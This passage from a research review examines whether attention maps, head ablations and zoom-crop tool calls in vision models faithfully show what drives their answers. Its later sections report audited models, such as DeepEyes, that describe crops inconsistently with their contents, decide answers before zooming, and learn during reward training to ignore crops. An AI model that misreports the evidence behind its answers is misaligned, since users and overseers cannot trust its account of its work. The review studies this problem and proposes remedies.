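Copying the attention patterns alone recovered more than three-quarters of the benefit of starting from the trained teacher, and distillation recovered all of it. The last row shows that bad patterns substantially hurt performance, even when the rest of the network can adapt to them. Attention copy works less well when the new images differ from those the teacher learned from. On photographs of plants and animals, it reached 69.1%, compared with 75.9% for further training the teacher and 49.7% for training from scratch.

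Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Transfer Is Not Universally Effective for Vision Transformers*, repeated the experiment with 20 teachers from 11 families of models. Transfer helped for seven families. For the other four, which include DINOv2 and CLIP, the student scored up to 5.1 percentage points lower than one trained from scratch. The main cause was that the student lacked components its teacher had. When the researchers added those components to the student, with random starting values, transfer helped for all four families. The same attention patterns can therefore help one network and harm another, depending on the networks' other components.

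Their results also show that how neatly an attention map outlines an object does not indicate how useful its pattern will be. They scored how well each teacher's last-layer map located the main object in a photograph. DeiT scored 51.6% and transferred successfully, while DINOv2 scored 69.8% and failed with the standard student. For a third family, BEiTv2, adding the missing components made transfer succeed even though the student's score for locating objects fell from 68.2% to 51.6%.

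Attention weights route information. A head might use them to link the two ends of a wing, to compare neighbouring patches of sky, or to add almost nothing, by putting weight on a "sink" token that contributes little. All of this can be essential to the computation even if none of the patches with high weights is evidence for the answer. Kang and colleagues found that the weights on sinks mattered although the sinks themselves contributed little. Their models improved slightly when they moved weight from sinks to other image tokens in selected heads, but when they did this in every head, the model could no longer produce answers.

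A heat map also leaves out most of the attention pattern. Li and colleagues estimate that their teacher model computes about 10 million attention values for each image, whereas a map of the last layer shows one number per patch.

Attention copy also shows that even the full set of attention weights does not determine what a network uses. The student has the same attention maps as its teacher for any photograph, but it uses them to name what is in the picture, while the teacher used them to fill in missing pixels and had never learned any categories. The student also learned its own features, which were no more similar to those of the further-trained teacher than the features of a network trained from scratch were.

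## What interventions find about soft attention maps

Researchers test a soft attention map by changing something and measuring the effect on the output. In *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention* (2017), Kim and Canny trained a network with soft attention to predict a car's steering angle from camera images. They then masked the bright regions of its attention map and kept only those that affected the predicted angle. Some bright regions had no real influence, and removing them left a simpler map.

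This *causal filtering* can only remove regions, so it cannot add one that mattered but received little weight. If it hides one region at a time, it also discards both copies of a cue that appears twice.

### Rollout and raw attention in removal tests

Later studies score whole maps. Su and Luo (2026), in *What Helps—and What Hurts*, compared four kinds of map on a standard vision transformer that divides each photograph into 196 patches. They zeroed the patches one by one, once from highest-ranked to lowest and once in reverse. The faithfulness score is the area under the curve when the lowest-ranked patches are zeroed first, minus the area when the highest-ranked are zeroed first. A random ranking would score about 0, because reversing a random order gives another random order.

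| Map | ImageNet | VOC | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Relevance scores | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| AG-CAM (attention and gradients) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| BiCAM (attention, values and gradients) | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.44 |

Rollout scored well above 0 on all three collections of photographs, so its maps contain some information about what the network needs, but it came last on each. The gap was much wider on VOC and COCO, where the test photographs contained two classes of object, probably in large part because Rollout doesn't produce a separate map for each class. BiCAM does. In a photograph of an elephant and a zebra, its map for "tusker" marks the elephant as supporting evidence and the zebra as evidence against, and its map for "zebra" reverses the two.

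Su and Luo developed BiCAM themselves, and it leads AG-CAM on ImageNet by only 0.01. The larger difference, between rollout and the three class-aware methods, is less likely to depend on who ran the test. The usual problem with blanked patches still applies.

Su and Luo's tests of BiCAM's settings also show that a more faithful map can be less plausible. The temperature setting controls how evenly the method spreads the attention weights. Raising it from 2 to 3 improved the faithfulness score on VOC from 0.46 to 0.49, but the map's overlap with the outline of the object fell from 0.37 to 0.21. Using all twelve layers instead of the last eight also made the map slightly more faithful and worse at outlining objects. Su and Luo kept the settings that located objects best, so their published maps predict the effect of removing patches slightly less well than the alternatives.

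In *GLIMPSE*, Shen (2025) tested maps on Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model with 32 billion parameters. The questions came from VQA-HAT, a dataset that includes heat maps made by people answering the same questions. Shen used only open-ended questions with heat maps from at least three people, and averaged those maps.

The test measured how probable the model found its own original answer as patches disappeared from the image or returned to a blurred copy. Shen rescaled the results so that 1 stands for the intact image and 0 for the fully blurred one. These are the average values over the first 30% of patches:

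| Map | Removing patches (lower is better) | Restoring patches (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.90 | 0.13 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.78 | 0.25 |
| Raw attention | 0.72 | 0.25 |
| GLIMPSE | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| Human attention | 0.59 | 0.50 |

The human maps predicted the model's sensitivity better than its own attention weights did, and even slightly better than GLIMPSE, Shen's method, which combines attention with gradients and gives later layers more influence. Rollout was again the worst. When Shen restored only the 5% of patches that rollout ranked highest, the model was on average less confident in its answer than when the whole image was blurred.

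The raw attention map in this test averages attention over every layer and every word of the answer. Attention sinks may explain part of its poor result, because an average over layers would include the large weights on background tokens that Kang and colleagues found to contribute little. Grad-CAM, which uses gradients, did worse than raw attention in the removal test and about the same in the other test.

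The human maps contain no information about this model. They probably did well because people marked the object the question was about, and a model that answers correctly usually needs that object too. Their shape may also have helped. Song and colleagues found that block-like maps tend to score better in removal tests, and human maps are likely to have fewer scattered bright spots than attention maps. Shen's comparison doesn't control for shape, for example with a swap test that uses human maps made for other images.

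A human map also cannot show where a model's focus differs from people's. A model correctly answered that one photograph showed a clay tennis court. GLIMPSE highlighted the clay surface and the lines, but people focused on the player.

### Whether a region raises or lowers the score

Removal curves combine the effects of many regions, so a map can score well even if its brightest region counts against the answer. The *faithfulness violation test* of Liu and colleagues checks that one region. It has three steps:

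1. Find the region with the largest weight, ignoring whether the weight is positive or negative.
2. Remove the region and subtract the model's new confidence in its original answer from its old confidence.
3. Count a violation if the weight and this difference have opposite signs.

Suppose an attention map gives its largest weight to the water in a gull photograph, and removing the water raises the probability of "gull" from 0.70 to 0.75. This is a violation because the weight is positive but the water's effect is negative (0.70 − 0.75 = −0.05).

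To reduce the influence of any one way of removing a region, Liu and colleagues averaged the results from three. They deleted the region from the input, set the attention paid to it to zero, or replaced it with a blank. On VQA 2.0, a collection of questions about photographs, they compared raw attention with versions that used all or part of the gradient:

| Weight given to each region | Violations |
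|---|---|
| Attention | 40% |
| Attention × sign of the gradient | 27% |
| Attention × size of the gradient | 25% |
| Attention × gradient | 6% |

The weights in the third row, like raw attention weights, can never be negative, so the improvement from 40% to 25% must come from ranking a different region highest. The full gradient improves both the choice of region and the direction assigned to it.

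The test counts any rise in the score as a violation, whether from 0.700 to 0.701 or from 0.700 to 0.900, so the 40% figure does not show how often the brightest region strongly opposed the answer. If a region has almost no effect, small accidental changes decide the result, and the region counts as a violation about half the time. Raw attention could therefore fail the test because it marks regions that lower the score or because it marks regions that hardly matter. Telling these apart would also require the size of each change.

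Either way, the result counts against reading the brightest region as the reason for the answer. Liu and colleagues found that older measures of faithfulness gave similar scores to maps with very different violation rates. They suggest that the regions just below the top one usually had the right sign, which hid the error.

### A head that attends to hospital labels

Researchers can also *ablate* (switch off) part of the network instead of altering the image. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) ablated attention heads to find out which parts of a network respond to the labels that hospitals stamp on chest X-rays. A classifier that relied on those labels could do well at one hospital and fail at another.

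One experiment ran 200 chest X-rays through a vision transformer trained on ordinary photographs. One of the model's 144 attention heads stood out. On an X-ray with the text "D CLINO" in the top left corner, this head put 34.6% of the class token's attention on a single corner patch, compared with about 0.5% if every patch had received an equal share.

That figure comes from one patch of one X-ray. Across the collection, the researchers compared attention to the nine patches in the top left corner with attention to the centre of the image. In 123 of the 200 X-rays (62%), the average corner patch received more than twice as much attention as the average central patch. In those 123, the corner patches each received 1.64% of the attention on average, or about 15% together.

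The researchers first covered the corner with a flat grey square to check whether the text attracted the head. Attention to the corner rose, apparently because the square stood out. They then filled the corner with a texture that matched its surroundings, and attention to it fell in 158 of the 200 images. Attention to the lungs rose by a factor of 1.52 in the images where the head had favoured the corner, and stayed the same in the others. This is good evidence that something about the marked corner drew the head's attention. The head may respond to any patch with strong contrast, since the X-rays in which it favoured the corner had more contrast there. The researchers also call it a "corner-contrast detector".

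The researchers then set the head's output to zero in two classifiers that others had trained on X-rays. This changed 10 of the 200 diagnoses (5.0%) in the first classifier and only one in the second. The changes in the first classifier were about as common in images where the head favoured the corner (4.9%) as in the rest (5.2%). When the researchers also removed two other heads with narrowly focused attention, 10.0% of diagnoses changed, again with no significant difference between the two groups of images.

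Muhumuza and Kalenzi argue that other heads carry the same information that this head collects from the corner, so the network can do without any one of them. They reject another explanation, that the classifiers do not use what this head collects. They warn that the reliance on labels may become visible only when the classifier is used at a hospital with different labels.

Their experiments do not rule out the first explanation. If a network uses the labels through several heads, removing the labels from the image should change some diagnoses. The researchers report how filling in the corner affected attention, but not how it affected the classifiers' diagnoses, so there is no evidence that the labels influenced the diagnoses.

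Removing three heads does not answer the question either. The other two heads were chosen because their attention was concentrated, but neither put more than about 9% on any one patch, and the study does not show that they attended to the labels. It also has no sham control that removes random heads and counts the changed diagnoses, so the 5.0% effect might be typical of any head in that layer.

Muhumuza and Kalenzi also trained the network further on the X-rays, and 98.4% of the images with the corner pattern still had it afterwards. They think the pattern survived training because the labels help to predict the diagnosis. But an unused head would also keep its pattern, because training makes little change to a part that hardly affects the error.

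### What removing a head can establish

Kadem and Zheng (2026) make the general case for head ablation in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, a review mainly about language models. If removing only one head changes the output, that head was contributing something. Like Atrey and colleagues, they treat maps as a source of hypotheses, and they recommend ablation as the way to test them.

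The most convincing evidence comes from interventions with selective effects. Kadem and Zheng describe work by Basile and colleagues (2025), who identified heads associated with particular topics. Removing the heads linked to countries made a language model worse at geography questions but did not reduce its accuracy on other subjects. In a vision-language model, reversing the contribution of heads linked to colour made the model leave colours out of its descriptions, and amplifying that contribution filled the descriptions with colour words. General damage to the network probably would not produce such specific effects. The X-ray study looked for a similarly selective effect, a change in diagnoses mainly in the images where the head favoured the corner, but did not find one.

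Ablation supports a much weaker conclusion when it has no effect, because networks often have more attention heads than they need. According to the review, removing about four-fifths of the heads from one translation model lowered its score on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, by only 0.15 points.

A second head can hide the effect of removing the first in two ways. Suppose a classifier outputs "pneumonia" whenever the evidence for it adds up to more than 1, and head A contributes 2 after reading a label. In the first case, head B reads the same label and also contributes 2, so removing either head leaves 2, which is still enough. In the second case, B contributes 2 only when A is missing, and researchers call it a *backup head*. In both cases, removing A alone doesn't change the answer, but removing both heads does.

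In the first case, A supplied half of the evidence in the normal network. In the second, it supplied all of it, even though the classifier reached the same answer without A. Measuring B's contribution before and after removing A would distinguish the two cases. It could also provide direct evidence for Muhumuza and Kalenzi's explanation, which requires one of them to be true.

Ablation can also exaggerate a head's importance. Later layers were trained with the head's normal output, and a row of zeros may be as unlike their usual inputs as a blanked patch is unlike the whole network's. One remedy is *mean ablation*, which replaces the output with its average over many inputs. For the X-ray head, one could instead insert the output it produces for the same X-ray with the label filled in. This would remove the head's response to the label and keep most of its other activity.

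One head can do several jobs, and zeroing its output stops all of them. Even if removing the X-ray head had changed most diagnoses, the changes might have come from what the head did with unmarked parts of the image. The map would have shown that the head attended to the corner, and the ablation would have shown that the head mattered, but neither would have shown that the corner did.

### When the hidden states change and the map does not

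A network can also become more sensitive to an object with almost no visible change in its attention map. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *STAR*, report such a case in models that control robots. A *vision-language-action model* takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. The researchers measured how strongly one such model, π0.5, responded to the object it was supposed to handle. They replaced the object's pixels with the image's average colour and computed:

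*object awareness* = ‖*h*(masked) − *h*(original)‖ / ‖*h*(original)‖

Here *h* is the *hidden state*, the list of numbers that a layer passes on, and the vertical bars stand for its length. A value of 0.05 means hiding the object changes the hidden state by 5% of its length. Object awareness rose through the model's early and middle layers and fell in the late ones, just before the model produced a movement.

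STAR tries to prevent this fall without retraining the model. Each layer normally adds an update to the hidden state. In the last third of the layers, STAR replaces that update with a running average:

new average = *β* × previous average + (1 − *β*) × current layer's update

For this model, *β* varied between 0.25 and 0.55. It was higher when the robot moved steadily, so more of the earlier layers' updates carried over, and lower when the robot turned or made fine adjustments.

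In one late layer, STAR raised object awareness from 0.056 to 0.087. The maps of attention from the movement tokens to the image looked much the same, and the object's share of attention stayed close to its original value in every layer the researchers plotted. They also calculated how much a slight change to each pixel would affect the movement, and the object's share of this influence rose in all five groups of tasks.

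Awareness increased partly because STAR made the hidden state more sensitive to masking in general. As a control, Zhao and colleagues masked the same number of scattered pixels or a background rectangle of similar size. The response to masking the object was 1.81 times the larger control response before steering and 1.98 times afterwards. These ratios imply that the larger control response also rose, from about 0.031 to 0.044, though proportionally somewhat less than the response to the object.

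The benefit for the robot's performance was uneven. On LIBERO-PRO, a set of simulated tasks, π0.5's average success rate rose from 48.2% to 50.1%. Nearly all of this gain came from tasks with changed goals, where success rose from 6.8% to 18.8%. Three of the other four groups declined slightly. Across all the models and simulated tests, the average gain was 4.0 percentage points.

The experiment shows that attention maps can fail to show a change in what the model does with image information after it passes through the attention layers. Anyone who used the maps to judge whether STAR worked would have concluded that it did almost nothing. The experiment does not show that attention is unimportant, since information from the image still has to pass through the attention layers to affect the movement.

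### Training models to have more faithful maps

Some researchers try to change the model so that its maps become better guides. Hundal, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *CAMAL*, use outlines of the relevant object in the training images. The "attention" in their method is a Grad-CAM heat map, not a set of attention weights, so the method also works for networks without attention layers. During training, they add this term to the usual error:

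*λ* × (average heat outside the object − average heat inside it)

Training minimizes the total, so it pushes the heat onto the object. If the average heat is 0.3 outside the object and 0.6 inside, the difference is −0.3, which lowers the total. The number *λ* sets how much this difference counts compared with getting the label right.

The researchers trained six kinds of network on three image datasets and measured how much of each map overlapped with the object's outline. For a vision transformer that identified cat and dog breeds, the overlap was 80.2%, compared with 3.2% when it was trained with rougher outlines from another model. This large gain is less surprising because the training rewarded almost exactly what the test measured.

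Hundal and colleagues separately assess faithfulness, which they define as how far the model's attention influences its decision. They report an improvement in faithfulness of over 35% compared with recent work, with similar or better accuracy on new images. The faithfulness claim is the more important one, because a network might learn to highlight the bird in its attention map while still recognising it by the water. Pruthi and colleagues' text models show that training can change a map without making it a better account of the decision. Only an intervention, such as hiding the bird and the water separately, can establish that the network itself has changed.

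Passing such a test would make the new network's maps more trustworthy, but it would not show that the original network's maps were wrong. The original network may have relied on the water, and its maps may have marked it correctly.

A different approach aims to make maps stable under *adversarial attacks*, which are tiny changes to pixels designed to mislead a network. Hu and colleagues (2024) proposed *Faithful Vision Transformers*, which add random noise to an image, remove it with a separate image-cleaning network, and give the result to an ordinary vision transformer. Averaging over several noisy copies makes the map harder to disturb.

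Kurek, Trejter and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers*, repeated the original study's main experiments. In one, they attacked the images and checked how well the maps still outlined the objects. In the other, they used 4,000 ImageNet photographs, removed 10% to 90% of the pixels in the order of the maps' ranking, and measured the network's accuracy. Their results broadly agreed with the original ones, with minor discrepancies. The extra processing used far more energy than the other methods.

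In their replication, Kurek and colleagues could not verify either of the two theorems they examined in its original form. They found a counterexample to one and proved a corrected version. The proof of the other relied on a condition that the original paper never defined.

Hu and colleagues' definition of "faithful" describes stability. It requires that the most important regions and the predictions stay mostly the same when the image changes slightly. A map that always marked the centre of the picture would meet this definition if the network's predictions were stable, even if the network never used the centre. The pixel-removal experiment is therefore better evidence of faithfulness than meeting this definition is.

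## Whether vision-language models read the regions they zoom into

Crop calls are easier to test than attention maps because a separate program cuts out the region and returns it to the model. A researcher can make that program return a different picture without changing the model or the original image.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, describe a typical crop tool. It takes the model from question to answer in five steps:

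1. The instructions that precede the question describe the tool. The model then receives the image and the question, such as what colour a distant cart is.
2. The model writes some reasoning and a request. The request contains the corners of a rectangle, on a scale from 0 to 1,000, and a short label for the object inside it.
3. A program reads the request, cuts out the rectangle and enlarges it. If it can't make sense of the request, it returns an error message.
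4. The program adds the crop to the end of the conversation. The model then receives the whole conversation again, including the original image and everything it has written.
5. The model either requests another crop or answers. In this version it has at most five turns.

A crop can help because the model uses a limited number of tokens for each picture. *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* introduces FaithTwI, a model that uses up to 10,240 tokens for the whole image and up to 2,048 for each crop. A cart that fills a thousandth of the image gets about 10 of those tokens, but a tight crop could give it hundreds.

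The same paper explains why people offer crops as evidence. Some models train on enlarged images but never zoom when they answer, so a user cannot tell which region mattered. A crop call shows which region the model zoomed into, but the paper adds that this is useful only if the model faithfully uses what the crop contains.

The full image stays in the model's input, so the answer could come from any part of it, not only the rectangles the model zooms into. The model's own words also stay in the input. If it writes "the green cart" while requesting a crop, it can later copy "green" from that sentence. This resembles encoding, except that the information is written in plain English. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* separates three routes to an answer: the original image, the pixels of the crop, and the request itself.

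### Swapping the first crop

*Learning to Think with Images Faithfully* also audits three models, DeepEyes, PixelReasoner and CodeV, all built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The questions came from VStar, a collection about small objects in large photographs that marks where each object is. The researchers kept everything up to the model's first request, then substituted their own picture, either a crop centred on the target or an image without it (a random crop, a grey image or a black image). Another language model then judged whether the response stated that the target was visible.

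| Model | Denied a visible target | Claimed an absent target in a random crop | Claimed it in a grey image | Claimed it in a black image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 1.6% | 98.8% | 97.6% | 98.0% |
| PixelReasoner | 2.3% | 56.9% | 95.3% | 95.1% |
| CodeV | 87.9% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 0.0% |

DeepEyes answered that the target was present almost every time, whatever the crop contained, while CodeV nearly always answered that it was absent. Each model's accuracy looks excellent if only one type of crop is counted, but over the target and random crops together, DeepEyes was right only 50.0% of the time and CodeV 55.2%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. PixelReasoner's results were more mixed. It correctly answered that the target was absent for 43% of the random crops, but it answered that the target was present for 95% of the blank pictures, perhaps because a picture of something else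 contradicts the expected content more clearly than a blank one does.

The audit counts a model as faithful if what it writes is consistent with the crop, which does not show that the crop determined the answer. DeepEyes might be describing the target from the original photograph, which is still in its input. Its sentence would then be true of the photograph, but the crop would be irrelevant. The paper also notes that its scores describe only the first response after a crop.

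Four people checked the automatic judge by labelling 672 responses without knowing which model wrote them. On the swapped pictures, the judge agreed with them 95.6% of the time. They also recorded what each model did after its first crop showed the wrong region. DeepEyes continued as if the target were there in 90.9% of cases, and PixelReasoner did so in 85.3%. CodeV zoomed again in 76.2% of cases, but it also reported visible targets as missing, so its retries do not show that it had checked the crop.

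DeepEyes often answers before it receives the crop. When asked about the cart, it wrote that the cart was green and chose that option before requesting the crop. It inferred an answer in advance on 88.0% of questions, and its final answer matched in 95.2% of those cases. So on about 84% of all questions, it requested the crop after inferring the answer it finally gave. This does not explain the other two models, since PixelReasoner inferred an answer in advance on 21.8% of questions and CodeV on 8.2%.

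The researchers also measured the share of attention each model gave the first crop while generating its next response. DeepEyes gave it 0.7% and CodeV 1.1%, which fits the idea that they didn't use it. But PixelReasoner gave it 6.0%, close to FaithTwI's 7.7%, even though FaithTwI did far better in the audit. The share of attention was therefore no better a guide to whether a model used the crop than the attention maps discussed earlier were to what their models used.

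Access to the tool raised the three models' accuracy by at most 3.0 percentage points, and sometimes lowered it. DeepEyes, for example, scored 81.8% on VStar with the tool and 83.8% without it. According to the paper's text, all three models called the tool on over 94% of questions, but its detailed results support this only for DeepEyes and CodeV. PixelReasoner called it on 75.9% of questions in VStar, 51.8% in HR-Bench 4K and 41.4% in HR-Bench 8K. Both HR-Bench sets are collections of very large images.

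### Why a model might learn to ignore its crops

The researchers trace the problem to training questions that a model can answer without zooming. If training rewards only the right answer, a model gets the same reward on these questions whether or not it reads the crop.

To see how the habit develops, they repeated DeepEyes' training with its published code and tested the model every ten steps. Over 80 steps, its accuracy on VStar without the tool rose from 71.9% to 83.3%. The rate at which it reported absent targets as visible rose from 51.7% to 100%, and the rate at which it reported visible targets as absent fell from 24.6% to zero. As training went on, the model needed its crops less, and what it wrote about them depended less on their contents. This fits the hypothesis, but two trends in one training run cannot show that one caused the other.

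CodeV's training rewarded it for zooming into the target, yet it reported most visible targets as absent. Teaching a model where to crop therefore doesn't ensure that it will read the crop.

The proposed remedy is to train on questions for which a good crop still helps the current model. A question qualifies if:

accuracy with the image and the correct crop − accuracy with the image alone ≥ *δ*

Suppose the model answers a question correctly 30% of the time from the image alone and 80% of the time when it also receives the correct crop. The difference is 0.5, so the question qualifies if the threshold *δ* is 0.5 or lower. If further training raises the image-only accuracy to 78%, the difference falls to 0.02 and the question will probably no longer qualify. About 23% of the questions that the researchers checked qualified.

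Three other parts support this selection:

- An extra reward encourages the model to answer without the tool when it reliably can. Otherwise a model that always zooms would have little practice at answering directly, and the first accuracy figure would be misleadingly low.
- In some training images, the researchers hid the evidence, so the right response is that nobody can answer the question. They made the same kinds of edit elsewhere in other images and left those questions answerable. This is a sham control built into the training data, and it stops the model from treating any visible edit as a sign that the question has no answer.
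- Before the main training, the model learns from 1,000 worked examples. Some show it recovering from a crop that missed the target.

The resulting model, FaithTwI, scored 90.1% on VStar and 77.3% on HR-Bench 8K, up from 78.5% and 67.9% for its base model. In the crop-swapping audit, it described 8.7% of visible targets as absent and 2.2% of absent targets as visible. When given a crop of the wrong region, it zoomed again 92.4% of the time. On HR-Bench 8K, it scored 5.8 points higher with the zoom tool than without it, a larger gain than the three audited models got from zooming.

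The researchers were testing their own method with their own audit, and the results after removing parts of the method give a more particular reason for caution:

| Version of FaithTwI | Denied a visible target | Claimed an absent target |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 8.7% | 2.2% |
| Without the selection of questions or the extra reward | 8.9% | 7.4% |
| Without the 1,000 worked examples | 0.0% | 96.3% |

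Without the worked examples, the model behaved much like DeepEyes, even though it had trained on questions that zooming helped to answer. With the examples but no selection, it did nearly as well as the full version. In the examples, the text after each crop describes its contents and states whether the target is visible, which is what the audit measures. The worked examples therefore seem to explain most of the improvement in the audit. Selection and the extra reward mattered more for accuracy, together raising the HR-Bench 8K score from 71.9% to 77.3%.

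These results weaken the claim that easy questions are the main cause of unread crops, but they do not refute it, because even the version without selection was trained on questions the researchers had designed to require close inspection.

### Counting what the tool fixes and breaks

Ma and colleagues studied how much of the improvement during training comes from the tool. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had no previous training with a crop tool, and Qwen3-VL-8B, which had. The reward depended only on the final answer. At regular checkpoints, they tested each model on the same six sets of questions with and without the tool, and split the difference into four parts:

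accuracy with the tool − accuracy without it = call gain + schema gain − call harm − schema harm

- *Call gain* is the share of all questions that the model gets wrong without the tool but right after calling it.
- *Schema gain* is the share that it gets wrong without the tool but right when the tool is available, although it makes no call. The "schema" is the description of the tool in the instructions.
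- *Call harm* is the share that it gets right without the tool but wrong after calling it.
- *Schema harm* is the share that it gets right without the tool but wrong when the tool is available, again without a call.

In a hypothetical example, a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly without the tool. When given the tool, it calls it on 30 of the 40 questions it had failed and gets 9 of them right. It also gets one of the other 10 right without a call. Of the 60 questions it had answered correctly, it gets 4 wrong after a call and 2 wrong without one. The net gain is 9 + 1 − 4 − 2 = 4 correct answers, so accuracy with the tool is 64%.

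Each part is a product of three shares. The call gain, for example, is the share of questions the model fails without the tool (0.40), times the share of those on which it calls the tool (0.75), times the share of those calls that lead to a right answer (0.30), which gives 0.09. The separate shares show whether a model seldom zooms or zooms often but gains little.

The equation is true by definition, so it holds for any model. It does not show that the pixels in the crop produced the correction, since the call also gives the model another turn of reasoning.

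To compare the sources of improvement, Ma and colleagues tracked how much accuracy without the cropping tool had changed since the start of training, and how much the gap between accuracy with and without the tool had changed. They added up the absolute size of each change over the whole run. The gap's share of the total is the *tool contribution ratio*, which was 0.30 for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.22 for Qwen3-VL, so most of the change was in what the models could do without cropping. They also trained models without the tool. These ended within one percentage point of the tool-trained models when both answered without it, so learning to answer from the whole image did not depend on receiving crops.

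Before this training, Qwen3-VL scored 53.0% without the tool and 61.2% with it. Afterwards, it scored 69.3% and 74.2%. The tool helped both times, but the gain from using it fell from about 8 points to about 5. The ratio of 0.22 does not reflect whether this gap grew or shrank, so it does not mean that the tool supplied 22% of Qwen3-VL's improvement.

Training mostly reduced the harm from calling the tool. Among questions that Qwen2.5-VL could already solve, the share it got wrong after a call fell from 39.8% to 4.4%. Among those it could not solve, the share it got right after a call rose only from 9.7% to 13.2%. For Qwen3-VL, the first share fell from 15.7% to 6.8%, and the second also fell, from 41.1% to 36.6%. The figures for unsolved questions somewhat understate the models' progress, because the questions that remain unsolved late in training are the hardest. On a fixed set of questions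 that the models failed at the start, they became substantially better at correcting their answers after a call.

Ma and colleagues also examined 370 questions from three collections that Qwen2.5-VL failed both before and after training, with or without the tool. The model had not called the tool on 271 of them. The researchers reviewed a random sample of 100 of these and judged that it should have called the tool on 82. They also labelled all 99 failures that followed a call. In 52, the crop was in the wrong place. In 37, the crop contained enough evidence for a person to answer, but the model still answered incorrectly. In the other 10, the crop was in the right place but the target was still hard to make out.

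The same study contains some of the best evidence that crops can help models answer questions in the way they appear to. The researchers collected every question that a trained model failed without the crop tool but answered correctly after calling it. Two PhD students and Gemini-3-Pro read each transcript and judged whether the crop had helped. The human and AI judgements were both positive for 174 of Qwen3-VL's 187 corrections (93.0%), compared with 52 of 82 (63.4%) for Qwen2.5-VL.

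This evidence mostly shows that the crops are plausible, since nobody changed them to test their effect, and it covers only successes. It is still stronger than a judgement about an arbitrary heat map, because the model had failed each of these questions when it could not crop. It is reasonable to think that most of these crops gave Qwen3-VL something it had been missing.

### Where the crops land

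*Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared models' crops with regions that people had marked. Its benchmark, ViEBench, has 200 questions about large photographs, with a box around the smallest region needed to answer each question. On average, this region covers less than 0.7% of the image. Half the questions ask about a visible detail, and the other half also require reasoning or background knowledge.

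On the questions about details, DeepEyes placed its crop well and answered correctly 41% of the time, and misplaced its crop but still answered correctly 38% of the time. Nearly half of its correct answers came with crops that missed the evidence. For Qwen3-VL-32B, the figures were 71% and 9%. The researchers report that Thyme answered correctly with misplaced crops 44% of the time, but this figure is apparently based on only 16 crops, because Thyme seldom used the tool.

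If a model answers correctly after zooming into a region that doesn't contain the evidence, it must have got the answer from the original image or guessed it. This shows, without any intervention, that the answer didn't come from the crop. A correct answer after a well-placed crop is harder to interpret, because the model could still have got it from the original image.

The benchmark's standard for a well-placed crop is also loose. A crop passes if it covers more than half of the marked box, or if more than half of the crop lies inside the box, so a crop of the entire photograph would pass. Li and colleagues found that Mini-o3 (another cropping model) and the Qwen3-VL models tended to request large crops, which may partly explain their better scores. A model can still answer wrongly when its crop is well placed, as Mini-o3 did in 28% of its results on the reasoning questions.

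### Sham crops and the final answer

*The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* tests the effect of crops on answers directly. Whenever a model requested a crop, the researchers returned one of the same shape from a random place in the same image. These are the results on VStar:

| Model | Accuracy without the tool (%) | With real crops (%) | With sham crops (%) | Runs that hit the call limit with sham crops (%) |
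|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3 | 83.3 | 83.8 | 0 |
| Thyme | 80.2 | 83.2 | 82.2 | 0 |
| PixelReasoner | 81.2 | 84.8 | 82.7 | 0 |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3 | 87.8 | 23.6 | 84.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0 | 86.4 | 38.2 | 50.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2 | 91.1 | 30.4 | 59.2 |

DeepEyes did as well with random crops as with the ones it had requested, and replacing its crops had close to zero effect on four other sets of questions. Together with the audit, this is strong evidence that the regions it crops generally do not show what its answers are based on. The evidence against Thyme is weaker, because there were few crops to replace if it cropped as rarely on these questions as it did on ViEBench.

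The large drops for the last three models overstate how much evidence the crops had supplied. Real crops had added only 6.9 points to Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy, so losing their evidence should lower it by about that much, not 60.7 points. The models often wrote that the crop did not match the request, requested another, and used up their calls without answering. When the researchers forced an answer at the limit, the models recovered part of the loss but stayed well below their normal accuracy. The repeated requests suggest that these models read their crops, because a mismatch would not affect a model that ignored them.

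How much a model uses its crops also depends on the questions. When PixelReasoner received sham crops, its accuracy fell by only 2.1 points on VStar but by 15.1 points on MME-RealWorld-Lite, where tool access had raised its accuracy by 10.0 points.

A finer test changes one crop at a time. The researchers measured how strongly a model preferred the correct option by subtracting the probability of the most likely wrong option from that of the correct one. They measured this before the model requested a crop, after it received the real crop, and after it received a sham crop in response to the same request. The difference between the last two measurements is the *visual evidence gain*. The request is the same in both cases, so any effect of making it cancels out.

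DeepEyes's preference for the correct option rose by an average of 0.412 after a real crop and 0.359 after a sham one, so most of the rise came from making a zoom call and receiving a picture, whatever it showed. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the average rise was 0.200 after a real crop and 0.001 after a sham one, so nearly all of it came from the content of the crop.

Of Qwen3-VL-8B's crops, 56% had almost no effect. In 64% of its calls, the model already preferred the correct option by more than 0.95, which left little to gain. In the rest, the visual evidence gain averaged 0.55, compared with 0.10 for DeepEyes. A model that can read its crops may therefore still make many calls whose crops play no part in the answer. Reading a crop can also do harm, since in the runs that Qwen3-VL-8B eventually got wrong, real crops moved it further from the correct option than sham crops did.

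### Rewarding crops that matter

Some training methods now try to reward a crop for its effect on the answer. *TACO* (2026) has the model answer before and after the tool call and scores the change. This shows whether the extra step helped, but the second answer also comes after the model has made the request and reasoned further. The paper states that its measure does not isolate the effect of the image.

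*When Should a VLM Look?* (2026) compares three answers from the same point in a conversation: one given immediately, one given after the real crop, and one given after random patches of the same size as a sham. Suppose their scores are 0.30, 0.85 and 0.80 (invented numbers). Making the zoom call raised the score by 0.55, but the real crop's pixels accounted for only 0.05 of that. The method rewards a call only if both gains exceed a threshold and the final answer is right, and it penalizes all other calls.

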